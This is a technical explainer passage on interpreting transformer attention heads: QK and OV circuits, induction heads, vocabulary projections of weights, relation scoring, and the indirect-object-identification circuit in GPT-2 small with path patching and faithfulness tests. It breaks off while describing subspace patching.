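To describe an attention head's job from its weights, we have to work out where it attends and what it writes as a result, because a head, unlike a neuron, has no fixed output vector to project. Elhage and colleagues turned the weights that control each of these two steps into a table of word pairs.

### Two tables for each head

A head has four weight matrices, called *Q*, *K*, *V* and *O* here. Suppose *xᵢ* is the residual-stream vector at the current position and *xⱼ* is the vector at an earlier one. The head multiplies the first by *Q* to get a query and the second by *K* to get a key. The dot product of the two is an attention score:

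score(*i*, *j*) = (*Q* *xᵢ*) · (*K* *xⱼ*) = *xᵢ*ᵀ (*Q*ᵀ*K*) *xⱼ*

Standard models also divide the score by the square root of the head's dimension. A softmax then turns the scores for position *i* into attention weights *aᵢⱼ*, and the head writes

output at *i* = sum over all *j* up to *i* of *aᵢⱼ* (*O* *V*) *xⱼ*

The four matrices affect what a head does only through two products, *Q*ᵀ*K* for the QK circuit and *OV* for the OV circuit. In most of the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, the residual stream had 768 dimensions and each head had 64, so *Q*, *K* and *V* are 64 × 768 matrices, *O* is 768 × 64, and both products are 768 × 768. Because *V* reduces each vector to 64 numbers before *O* expands it, a head can carry at most 64 independent numbers from one position to another.

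In the first layer, *xⱼ* is just a token's embedding, so both circuits can be written in terms of tokens. With *e* for an embedding and *u* for an unembedding vector, the entries are

QK score (current token *c*, earlier token *s*) = *e_c*ᵀ (*Q*ᵀ*K*) *e_s*

OV score (earlier token *s*, next token *t*) = *u_t* · (*O* *V* *e_s*)

If the OV score from "France" to "Paris" is 5 and the head puts 0.6 of its attention on "France", the head adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" before normalisation. The full tables are *E*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*KE* and *UOVE*, where *E* is the embedding matrix and *U* is the unembedding matrix. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

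Researchers can study the two tables separately because, once the attention weights are fixed, a head's output is a linear function of its input. The QK table is harder to read because the softmax handles each current token's scores separately. Adding 10 to every score for the current token "in" would leave its attention unchanged, so a score of 8 for "in" and a score of 8 for "at" may mean quite different amounts of attention. Elhage and colleagues found no clearly correct way to put the scores on one scale.

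### What models with no layers and one layer learn

Elhage and colleagues trained transformers without feed-forward layers to find out how much of a model these tables can explain. The first had no layers at all. It embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it, so its logits are *UE* applied to that token. Because it has no access to earlier tokens, the best it can do is approximate how often each token follows another. Every larger transformer has the same direct path, which often seems to supply pairs that general grammar wouldn't predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

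In a model with one attention layer, the logits are the sum of this direct path and one term for each head. Each head's term links three tokens in a pattern of the form "A … B, then C", called a skip-trigram. For example, when "Israel" has appeared earlier and the current token is "K", one skip-trigram raises the probability of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", Israel's parliament. The QK table links "K" to "Israel", and the OV table links "Israel" to "nes".

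Most heads in the one-layer models mainly copy earlier tokens. Their OV tables raise the score of whatever token the head attends to, while their QK tables limit attention to tokens that could plausibly come next. For example, if "lambda" has appeared in a document, it becomes more likely after the backslash that opens a command in the typesetting language LaTeX. Some copying reflects how the tokenizer splits words. " Ralph" with a space in front is one token, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads therefore attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and promote "alph".

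The tables also predict mistakes. The OV scores for "keep" are the same whether the current token is "in" or "at", because the current token affects only how much attention "keep" gets. So if a single head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the weights. They didn't measure how much the errors worsened the model's predictions, and they expected other components to mask some of them in larger models.

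After this analysis, one-layer models have no hidden algorithm left to discover, but their tables have billions of entries, too many for anyone to hold in mind. The researchers compare this to understanding a giant linear regression. As in a regression, individual entries can mislead. A head might have a score of zero for a useful pair of tokens because another head already handles that pair.

### Testing for copying with eigenvalues

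Because the tables are so large, Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the OV table to look for signs that a head copies. An eigenvector of a matrix *M* is a vector *v* that *M* only scales, so that *Mv* = λ*v*, where the eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. In an OV table, a positive eigenvalue roughly corresponds to a group of tokens, such as plural nouns, that raise one another's scores when the head attends to them.

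A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. But 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model had mostly positive eigenvalues, which matched what the researchers saw when they read the tables. The calculation takes little compute because *UOVE* has the same non-zero eigenvalues as *VEUO*, which is only 64 × 64.

However, positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that every token promotes itself. Suppose a vocabulary has two words and a head has these OV scores:

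| Word the head attends to | Effect on "cat" | Effect on "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | −1 | −3 |
| "dog" | +2 | +4 |

Both eigenvalues of this table are positive (1 and 2), yet the head lowers the score of "cat" when it attends to "cat". The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the scores that words give themselves, here −1 + 4 = 3. Positive eigenvalues therefore show that a head copies on average, but a high score for one word, such as "dog", can outweigh a negative score for another, such as "cat".

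Copying is also hard to define exactly. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that pick up a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. These heads carry over properties of a word without necessarily making the word itself more likely. The researchers treated the eigenvalue test as strong evidence of copying, but not as proof.

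### How heads combine

With two attention layers, a head in the second layer can use what heads in the first layer wrote. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and distinguish three kinds, according to which matrix of the later head receives the earlier head's output:

- In Q-composition, the earlier output changes the query, so it affects what the later head looks for from the current position.
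- In K-composition, it changes the key at an earlier position, so it affects which searches that position will match.
- In V-composition, it changes the information that the later head carries away once it attends somewhere.

V-composition makes two heads act like an extra head, called a virtual attention head. If the earlier head has attention pattern *A*₁ and OV circuit *M*₁, and the later head has *A*₂ and *M*₂, the virtual head has pattern *A*₂*A*₁ and OV circuit *M*₂*M*₁. Two heads that each attend to the previous token would together move information forward by two tokens. A model with two layers of 12 heads has 144 pairs with one head from each layer, so virtual heads could in theory do a lot of the model's computation.

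Virtual heads, which are paths that run through two attention heads in succession, mattered little in the two-layer model the researchers examined. Removing all of these paths while holding attention patterns fixed had only a small effect on the model's prediction error. The researchers thought virtual heads might matter more in larger models.

To find pairs of heads that combine, the researchers multiplied the heads' relevant weight matrices and compared the size of the product with the sizes of the original matrices. Their published diagram showed only K-composition between a single first-layer head and several second-layer heads. They later found a bug in the code used to make it. The corrected diagram still shows the main link, but two of the second-layer heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

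### Deriving the induction head

That main link is what lets the model continue repeated text, as in the "Dursley" example. Elhage and colleagues call the second-layer heads that do this induction heads. Suppose a first-layer head always attends to the previous token and has OV circuit *P*. Leaving out the other heads, the stream at position *j* after the first layer is

*xⱼ* = *eⱼ* + *P* *eⱼ₋₁*

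The stream at *j* now holds information about two tokens, the one at *j* and the one before it. When a second-layer head compares the current token with position *j*, its attention score therefore includes the term

*eᵢ*ᵀ (*Q*ᵀ*K*) *P* *eⱼ₋₁*

This compares the current token with the token just before *j*. If the weights make the term large when those two tokens are the same, the second head attends to whatever came after an earlier copy of the current token. If its OV circuit also copies, it promotes that following token. In the text "Vera Lund sang. Vera Lund", with each word and the full stop as one token, the two heads work like this:

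| Position | Current token | Information from the first head | Where the second head attends | Token it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vera | comes after the start marker | start marker | none |
| 2 | Lund | comes after "Vera" | start marker | none |
| 3 | sang | comes after "Lund" | start marker | none |
| 4 | . | comes after "sang" | start marker | none |
| 5 | Vera | comes after "." | position 2 | Lund |
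| 6 | Lund | comes after "Vera" | position 3 | sang |

At position 6, the second head attends to position 3, because that position comes after "Lund", and promotes the token there, "sang". When no position matches, the head attends to a special token that the researchers placed at the start of the text, and writes almost nothing.

A one-layer model can't do this, because the key at each position depends only on the position and the token there, not on the token before it. Elhage and colleagues note that there is a second way to build an induction head in models that store each token's position in the residual stream. Their own models didn't store positions there, so the shifted key was the mechanism to look for.

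To test the heads' behaviour, the researchers gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help on such text, but the induction heads still attended to the positions that the theory predicts. The researchers also checked the weights and found that all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues, both in the OV table and in the part of the QK calculation that passes through the previous-token head.

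This second check is partly circular, because the researchers had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition. They reply, fairly, that strong composition doesn't have to produce positive eigenvalues. Their ablations held attention patterns fixed, so they didn't directly test the link between the two heads, which works by changing attention. In a 2023 follow-up note, Chris Olah, one of the researchers, reports that other groups have reproduced the general results.

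The previous-token head's OV table alone would show little about its role in induction, because its output feeds into the keys of later heads. A researcher would find that contribution only by multiplying the head's weights with those of the later heads.

### Reading every weight as words

The tables are simplest in the first layer, where a head's input is token embeddings. A head in layer 15 of an ordinary model receives a mixture that many earlier heads and feed-forward layers have changed. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless proposes reading all the weights of such a model in terms of its vocabulary.

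They start from an identity. Suppose a matrix *U*′ could turn the token scores *Ux* back into the stream vector *x*, so that *U*′*Ux* = *x*. Any weight matrix *W* that acts on *x* can then be rewritten as acting on word scores, because

*Wx* = (*WU*′)(*Ux*)

The same substitution works for a head's QK and OV circuits and for the input weights of neurons. Dar and colleagues also split each head into smaller pieces, one for each of its dimensions, so a head with 64 dimensions has 64 pieces. Like a neuron, each piece has one vector that reads from the stream and one that writes to it.

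In practice they replaced *U*′ with the transpose of *U*, which doesn't satisfy the identity. An exact inverse exists, but people can read only the top few dozen of 50,000 entries, and with the exact inverse those entries represent the whole vector poorly. In GPT-2, the transpose of *U* is also the embedding matrix, so the approximate formula for an OV circuit gives the same table as *UOVE*.

The method also ignores bias terms and layer normalisation, and requires the model to end in a single matrix multiplication, as GPT-2 does. More importantly, like the logit lens, it assumes that every layer uses the same directions for words as the final layer.

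Dar and colleagues first read the weights of GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads. They found heads whose top word pairs related to geography, gender, spelling or parts of words. They chose these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common such heads are. In about 5% of cases, a neuron's input weights and value vector shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens.

They then ran the model on 60 film reviews and compared the most active weight vectors in each layer with the residual stream there. The weight vectors' top words covered more of the top words from that stream than from a randomly chosen stream vector, which suggests that the word lists are somewhat connected to what the model computes.

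The researchers also trained a smaller GPT-2 to tell positive reviews from negative ones and projected the changes in its weights. Many of the resulting lists contained words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". These words came from changes to the heads' query, key and value matrices and the neurons' input weights, but not from changes to the weights that write to the residual stream. Dar and colleagues call this curious and don't explain it. Anyone who examined only the weights that write to the residual stream would have missed these readable changes.

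Two further experiments compared separate models. When the same type of model is trained twice from different random starting points, the weights don't match up directly, but after projection onto the shared vocabulary, each layer of one model mostly matched the same layer of the other. The researchers also used the vocabulary to translate the internal vectors of one GPT-2 model into those of another that could classify reviews. This worked in 3 of 11 attempts, with about 70% accuracy where guessing would give 50%. These results support a shared space for words, but none of the experiments removed a head to test whether its word pairs predicted the effect.

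### Scoring heads for known relations

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned OV tables into scores and tested them by intervention. They collected word pairs for 20 relations, such as "France" and "Paris" for country to capital, or "fast" and "quick" for synonyms. A head's score for a relation *R* is

score for *R* = number of pairs (*s*, *t*) where *t* is among the head's top *k* tokens for *s* ÷ number of pairs for *R*

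For most relations *k* was 10, or 25 in the Llama 3.1 models, which have larger vocabularies. Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%, a threshold they set after comparing trained heads with randomly initialised ones. A head can therefore qualify as a country-to-capital head even if it fails on 85% of countries. To find heads that suppress the related word, the researchers rank the tokens in reverse.

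The researchers scored the heads of six models with up to 70 billion parameters and first checked whether the scores match what the heads output on real text. They ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and counted how often each head's output at the last token promoted the related word. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between this count and the score from the weights was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for capitals. It was only 0.36 for a word's last letter, but rose to 0.67 when the researchers forced each head to attend only to the word. So for some relations, context changes what a head does in ways that the table of single tokens doesn't capture.

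For the causal test, the researchers ranked heads by their score for a relation and set the outputs of the top ones to zero, up to 150 heads in most models. They compared the damage with that from removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads. They also tested whether removing the relation's heads harmed performance on other tasks. The table shows some of the accuracies for Pythia 12B.

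| Relation | Intact model | Relation's heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before and after removing the relation's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Year to next year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| Copying names | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90, 0.92 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Noun to pronoun | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.90, 0.88 |
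| Copying any word | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |

Removing the heads for capitals eliminated that ability completely and left the model's other tasks unaffected. Removing the heads for comparatives also cut accuracy on other tasks by almost a third, so those heads do other work as well. The drops were often smaller in the Llama 3.1 models, but for 9 of the 11 relations they were still larger than the drops in both comparisons.

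These experiments show that the scores can identify a group of heads that a task needs, but they are weaker evidence about any single head in the group. The researchers removed heads with scores above zero until they reached the limit, so the removed group could include heads well below their own 15% threshold. They also chose comparison tasks so that fewer than 15% of the target relation's heads also implemented the comparison relation. This makes the test fair to the method but excludes relations that rely on many of the same heads.

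This sharing is common. Elhelo and Geva sorted the relations into four categories (knowledge, language, translation and simple algorithms). Of the heads with at least one relation, 38% in GPT-2 XL had relations from more than one category, compared with 11% in Llama 3.1 70B. Scores for a given relation also varied gradually across heads, with no sharp divide between a few high-scoring heads and the rest. In GPT-2 small, the method recovered the name-copying heads of a circuit other researchers had already mapped, and found 25 more heads with similar scores.

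Testing heads against a list of relations can only reveal jobs on that list. For a broader search, Elhelo and Geva took the 30 tokens whose embeddings each head's OV circuit enlarges most, listed the top five outputs for each token, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. It found one for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, including a head that maps units of time to longer ones, such as "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". In 80% of the cases checked, GPT-4o agreed with human judges on whether there was a pattern. It found fewer patterns in early layers, where heads may not yet work with directions that represent output words.

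All of these scores come from the OV circuit, so they can show that a head promotes "Paris" when it attends to "France", but they can't show under what conditions it attends to "France". Pairs of tokens also can't express a job that depends on position, such as attending to the previous token, which the induction circuit needs to work.

### When several heads share one job

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, examined previous-token attention without assuming it belongs to a particular head. They split each weight matrix of a small language model into simple pieces called subcomponents. Each has one vector that detects something in the input and another that sets the output when that thing is present. In a query matrix, the output vector covers the queries of every head in the layer, so one subcomponent can change where all of them attend.

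The method trains the subcomponents so that the model needs only a few of them on any input. The rest should be removable in any combination, including those an optimiser selects to do the most damage. The model had four layers with six heads each, and 67 million parameters. Its 24 weight matrices yielded about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which about 205 were necessary at a typical token.

One head in the second layer looked like a standard previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Several other heads in the layer also gave that token a substantial share. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query subcomponent (316) and one key subcomponent (329), both of which were necessary on more than 96% of tokens. In several heads, the two interact most strongly when the positions are close together.

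When the researchers removed subcomponent 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent in the layer made almost no visible difference. In individual prompts, the researchers also subtracted only the part of the attention scores that comes from 316 and 329 together, which removed attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had it.

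The heads don't seem to be redundant copies of one another, though. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parts of the residual stream that the heads' OV circuits read from, and found overlaps close to or slightly below what random matrices would give. The effects were weak, so they suggest only cautiously that several heads share a rule for where to attend in order to carry more information together than one head could. If so, the attention rule is hard to describe by looking at one head, although a single head is still a reasonable unit for describing what information it moves.

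A single subcomponent can also contribute to more than one behaviour. Number 316 also works with another key subcomponent, number 119, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words. Together they direct attention to the boundaries between phrases. Removing 316 should therefore disturb both behaviours, which we can distinguish only by looking at the pairs. Other behaviours are nearly confined to one head. For example, a pair that links verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it" acts mostly in a single head, with a small contribution from a second.

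Bushnaq and colleagues measured how these removals affected attention, not the model's predictions, so their results don't show how much the model's performance depends on the shared rule. The decomposition is also incomplete. When the researchers kept only the subcomponents it marked as necessary, the model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Removing supposedly unnecessary subcomponents could also wreck the output if an optimiser searched for damaging combinations for longer than the one used in training. The finding comes from one small model, and larger ones may not divide their attention in the same way.

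This suggests that studies removing heads one at a time could underestimate a behaviour's importance. Removing only the most obvious previous-token head from this model would leave the other heads still attending to recent tokens. Elhelo and Geva avoided part of this problem by removing heads in groups, but they chose the groups from OV tables, which don't show whether heads share an attention rule.

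## How does GPT-2 small pick the right name in a sentence?

GPT-2 small usually continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model makes this prediction at the final "to", so information about which name has appeared twice must reach that position from earlier ones. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The study used both vocabulary projections and interventions, so it is a good example of what each kind of evidence can establish.

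### The task and the comparison sentences

Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random first names, places and objects. Either name could come first in the opening clause. The person named twice always did the giving, so the right answer was the name that had appeared once.

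Across 100,000 sentences, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the repeated name. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences, but its probability averaged only 49%, so a large share of the probability went to words other than the two names.

The researchers also needed sentences without the information the model uses to choose a name, so they filled the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". The grammar is unchanged, but no name is repeated, so there is no single right answer.

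"Interpretability in the Wild" removes a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences that follow the same template but contain three different names. The average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name would fit next, and loses the details that vary. Averaging over the original sentences would also have kept the fact that one name is repeated, which is the information the method is meant to remove. The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 small chooses between Mary and John, but not why it expects a name in the first place.

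### Path patching

Because ablation combines direct and indirect effects, it can't show whether a head writes the answer itself or affects other heads that do. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these cases. It tests the connection between one head, the sender, and one receiver, which can be the final residual stream or the queries, keys or values of later heads. The method takes four runs of the model:

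1. Run the model on the three-name sentence and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original sentence and save the output of every head.
3. Run it on the original sentence again, but give the sender its output from the three-name sentence and hold all other heads at their original outputs. Save the value that the receiver would now have.
4. Run it on the original sentence once more, set the receiver to the saved value, and let everything after the receiver respond as usual.

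The researchers then compare the logit difference in the last run with that in the original run, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences. A large drop means the connection helps the model prefer Mary.

The third run holds the other heads fixed, which blocks every route from the sender that passes through another head. Routes through feed-forward layers stay open because those layers recompute their outputs. A "direct" effect in this study therefore includes effects that pass through feed-forward layers, which a vocabulary projection leaves out.

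The table lists the heads that Wang and colleagues found, roughly in the order the model uses them. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

| Class | Heads | Where they attend | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | from "went" to the first "John" | record at "went" that "John" came before it |
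| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | from the second "John" to the first | record where "John" appeared before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | from the second "John" to "went" | record the same thing by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | from the final "to" to the second "John" | turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | from the final "to" to "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
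| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | from the final "to" to "Mary" | lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | varies | take over when the name movers are missing |

### The heads that write the answer

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first used the final residual stream as the receiver and tested every head at the last position. Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect on the logit difference. Replacing the outputs of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered it sharply, and replacing those of heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

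To learn how the heads identified by this intervention affect the choice of name, the researchers examined their attention and outputs. The three helpful heads gave "Mary" an average of 0.59 of their attention. Across 500 sentences, the more a head attended to a name, the larger its output's projection onto that name's unembedding vector, with a correlation above 0.81. The researchers left out the final normalisation after finding that approximating it gave similar results.

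They also tested whether the heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first feed-forward layer, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix, and projected the result onto the vocabulary. This simulates the head attending only to that name. The copy score is how often that name is among the top five tokens. All three heads scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head, so Wang and colleagues called them name movers. Elhelo and Geva later identified these heads too, using scores calculated from weights.

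The two negative name movers attend in much the same way as the name movers, but write in the opposite direction to the name they attend to. When the researchers reversed the sign of the OV matrix, these heads had a copy score of 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads work against the right answer to prevent overconfidence, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily, but they didn't test this.

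Path patching shows that the name mover heads affect which name the model picks, and the projections show that they do so by copying a name. Neither result explains why these heads attend to "Mary" instead of "John".

### How the model avoids the repeated name

A name mover would copy "John" just as readily if it attended there, so Wang and colleagues next looked for what controls its attention. They made the name movers' queries the receiver and found four earlier heads with a significant effect, the S-inhibition heads. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

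Projecting an S-inhibition head's output onto the vocabulary wouldn't reveal this role, because the output works by changing the queries of later heads. The researchers therefore used interventions to work out what information the output contains, and they proposed two signals. A token signal identifies the repeated name, so the name movers avoid "John" wherever it appears. A position signal identifies where the repeated name first appeared, so the name movers avoid that position whatever name is there.

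To separate the signals, the researchers took the four heads' outputs from altered sentences and inserted them into the original run. If the altered sentence begins "When John and Mary" and John still does the giving, the repeated name is the same but its position has changed. If it begins "When Alice and Tom" and Tom does the giving, the position is the same but the name is unrelated. Combining such changes gave these logit differences between Mary and John:

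| Repeated name in the altered sentence | Same position as in the original | Other position |
|---|---|---|
| John | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Mary | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Changing only the position is enough to make the model prefer John on average. Changing only the name weakens the preference for Mary but doesn't reverse it. Wang and colleagues found that a simple sum approximates all six results, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

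logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Here *position* is 1 if the position signal is original and −1 if it is reversed. *Token* is 1 for John, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for Mary. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal.

The position signal seems to encode the distance between the two mentions of the name rather than a fixed place in the text. The researchers lengthened the opening of the sentences, which moved both mentions along by the same amount, and inserted the heads' outputs from these sentences into the original run. The logit difference hardly changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. They don't know exactly how the heads encode this distance, but a list of words is a poor way to describe it.

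### Where the position signal comes from

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", but their output depends on the position of the first, so earlier heads must have already moved that information to the second "John". Path patching, with the S-inhibition heads' values as the receiver, identified four heads that do this. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to "went", the word after the first "John". Three more heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) have less distinct attention patterns and act through the S-inhibition heads' keys.

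The researchers then replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with their outputs on sentences with a changed position signal. This produced a drop at least 88% as large as the one from patching the S-inhibition heads. Using outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions produced a drop less than 8% as large. These early heads therefore supply the position signal and almost none of the token signal.

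Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend in the same way as induction heads, which rely on previous-token heads. Wang and colleagues looked for previous-token heads by using the induction heads' keys at "went" as the receiver, and found 2.2 and 4.11. They also ran the model on random sequences of 100 tokens, each repeated once. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five heads with the strongest induction pattern.

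On the random sequences, heads 5.5 and 6.9 also raised the logit of the token that had followed the earlier copy. They should therefore promote "went" at the second "John", and a reader relying on a vocabulary projection would describe them that way. That description works for repeated text, but it misses their role in this sentence, where later heads use the location of the match and don't use the word "went".

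The evidence for this early part of the circuit is weaker than the evidence for the name movers. Wang and colleagues didn't use the weights to check that the duplicate-token heads detect matching tokens or copy positions, or work out how an induction head's output comes to contain a position. The attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads are also unexplained.

### Heads that compensate for missing ones

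When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, much less than expected if these heads write most of the answer.

The researchers repeated the path-patching experiment on the model with the name movers removed. Some heads that had previously added a little to the logit difference now contributed the most to it. The two negative name movers lowered the logit difference less than before, and one of them, 10.7, began to raise it. The researchers selected the eight strongest heads that didn't already belong to another class and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names about equally, and two attended mainly to "John".

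This kind of compensation, often called self-repair, makes the name movers look dispensable when ablation is the only test. Path patching avoids the problem when it measures effects on the output, because it holds the other heads fixed so they can't compensate. It estimates what a head contributes in an ordinary run, while ablation measures how well the model performs without that head.

Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so favours networks that still work without them. They didn't test this and weren't sure that self-repair occurred outside this task, but it does seem to. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which normally dormant backup behaviour in large language models caused patching to miss components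 that mattered.

### Three tests of the whole circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests of a whole circuit, because evidence about individual heads doesn't show that the list is complete or that every head on it belongs there. Let *F*(*C*) be the average logit difference when the heads in circuit *C* work normally and every other head's output is replaced by its average over the three-name sentences. *M* is the full model, and *K* is a set of heads that the researchers remove.

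Faithfulness asks whether the circuit performs like the full model:

faithfulness gap = |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|

The gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's 3.56.

A circuit can pass this test and still omit half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate sets of heads, either of which can do the task alone. The first set by itself would be perfectly faithful. The omission becomes obvious only if the researcher removes that set from both the circuit and the model, because the circuit then has nothing left while the model carries on with the second set. Completeness therefore requires the two to stay similar whatever heads from the circuit are missing:

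incompleteness for *K* = |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

There are far too many possible sets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues first tried random sets and whole classes, such as all the name movers. The gaps were small. They then built sets one head at a time, choosing heads to make the gap as large as possible, and found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference. The sets with large gaps mixed heads from several classes (one contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head), so the researchers learned little from them about what the circuit lacks.

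Minimality asks whether each head *v* is needed. For every head, there should be some set *K* for which removing *v* as well makes a noticeable difference:

contribution of *v* = |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*C* without *K* and *v*)|

Without any of the four S-inhibition heads, for example, the circuit's logit difference was only 0.24, and restoring head 8.10 raised it to 1.01. At the other extreme, restoring backup head 9.0 to a circuit without the name movers and negative name movers raised the logit difference from 0.41 to 0.45. Every head met the very low threshold of contributing at least 1% of the model's original logit difference.

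The 87% figure is not enough to judge the circuit, as a comparison with a smaller one shows. Wang and colleagues built a simple version with 13 heads and no backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was about 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. This is partly because negative name movers lower the circuit's logit difference, so including them can worsen the match with the full model even though the model uses them. The smaller circuit proved incomplete when tested with random sets and whole classes of heads, while the full circuit largely passed these tests. But under the targeted search, both circuits had similarly large gaps.

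### Using the circuit to predict mistakes

According to this account, the model finds the right name by avoiding the repeated one, so it should make more mistakes if both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the part where John gives her something. As a control, they added the same kind of sentence about John.

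| Text | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the person giving | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the person receiving | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control rules out that just any extra sentence confuses the model. This is good evidence that GPT-2 small relies on repetition where a human reader would rely on the meaning of "gave".

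It's weaker evidence for the particular heads in the circuit. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit, and any mechanism that detects repeated names would produce the same mistakes. The model also gave the right name the higher probability more than three-quarters of the time, even in the altered sentences. In those sentences, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a behaviour the original analysis doesn't cover.

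### The missing feed-forward layers

All 26 components in the circuit are attention heads. Wang and colleagues focused on heads because only attention can move information between positions, and they left the feed-forward layers running normally when they measured the circuit's performance. The 87% is therefore the performance of the 26 heads together with every feed-forward neuron in the model.

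In a separate experiment, the researchers removed feed-forward layers. Removing the first one reversed the model's preference, so it favoured the wrong name on average. Removing any other single layer had little effect, but removing all the layers after the first at once lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The later layers are therefore necessary as a group, but the study doesn't show what they do. They might refine the names' representations, help carry the position signal, or just keep the residual stream in the range that later heads need.

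The circuit is also specific to one small model. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads that directly affect the answer, but some of them didn't attend to either name.

### Does the score depend on how researchers remove heads?

The faithfulness score depends on several choices that researchers could reasonably have made differently. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six. For instance, a researcher can replace an output with zero, an average or the output from another prompt, at every position or only at some. They compared seven earlier studies of model components and found that no two had made all the same choices. When they varied the choices for the name circuit and other published circuits, the scores often changed a lot.

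One of their criticisms applies particularly to Wang and colleagues, who described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by removing whole heads. The remaining heads kept all their connections to one another, including those that the published diagram leaves out. The 87% is therefore stronger evidence for the choice of heads and positions than for the connections in the diagram. The evidence for those connections comes from path patching, which tested many of them separately.

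Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. The three-name averages, for example, supply the information that a name should come next. If the replacement outputs were zeros, the circuit would have to provide that information too. A score of 87% is only meaningful alongside a description of what replaced the missing heads. Miller and colleagues don't claim that the circuit is wrong or that one kind of ablation is correct.

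### Can patching create the effect it seems to find?

The position signal has only two values, since the repeated name comes either first or second, so a single direction in the residual stream could carry it. Makelov and colleagues looked for that direction with subspace patching, which replaces only part of a vector. If *v* is a direction of length one, *a* is the vector in the current run and *b* is the vector from another run, the patched vector is

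*a* + (*v* · *b* − *v* · *a*) *v*

The direction *v* comes from distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching it changes the model's answer in the desired way.

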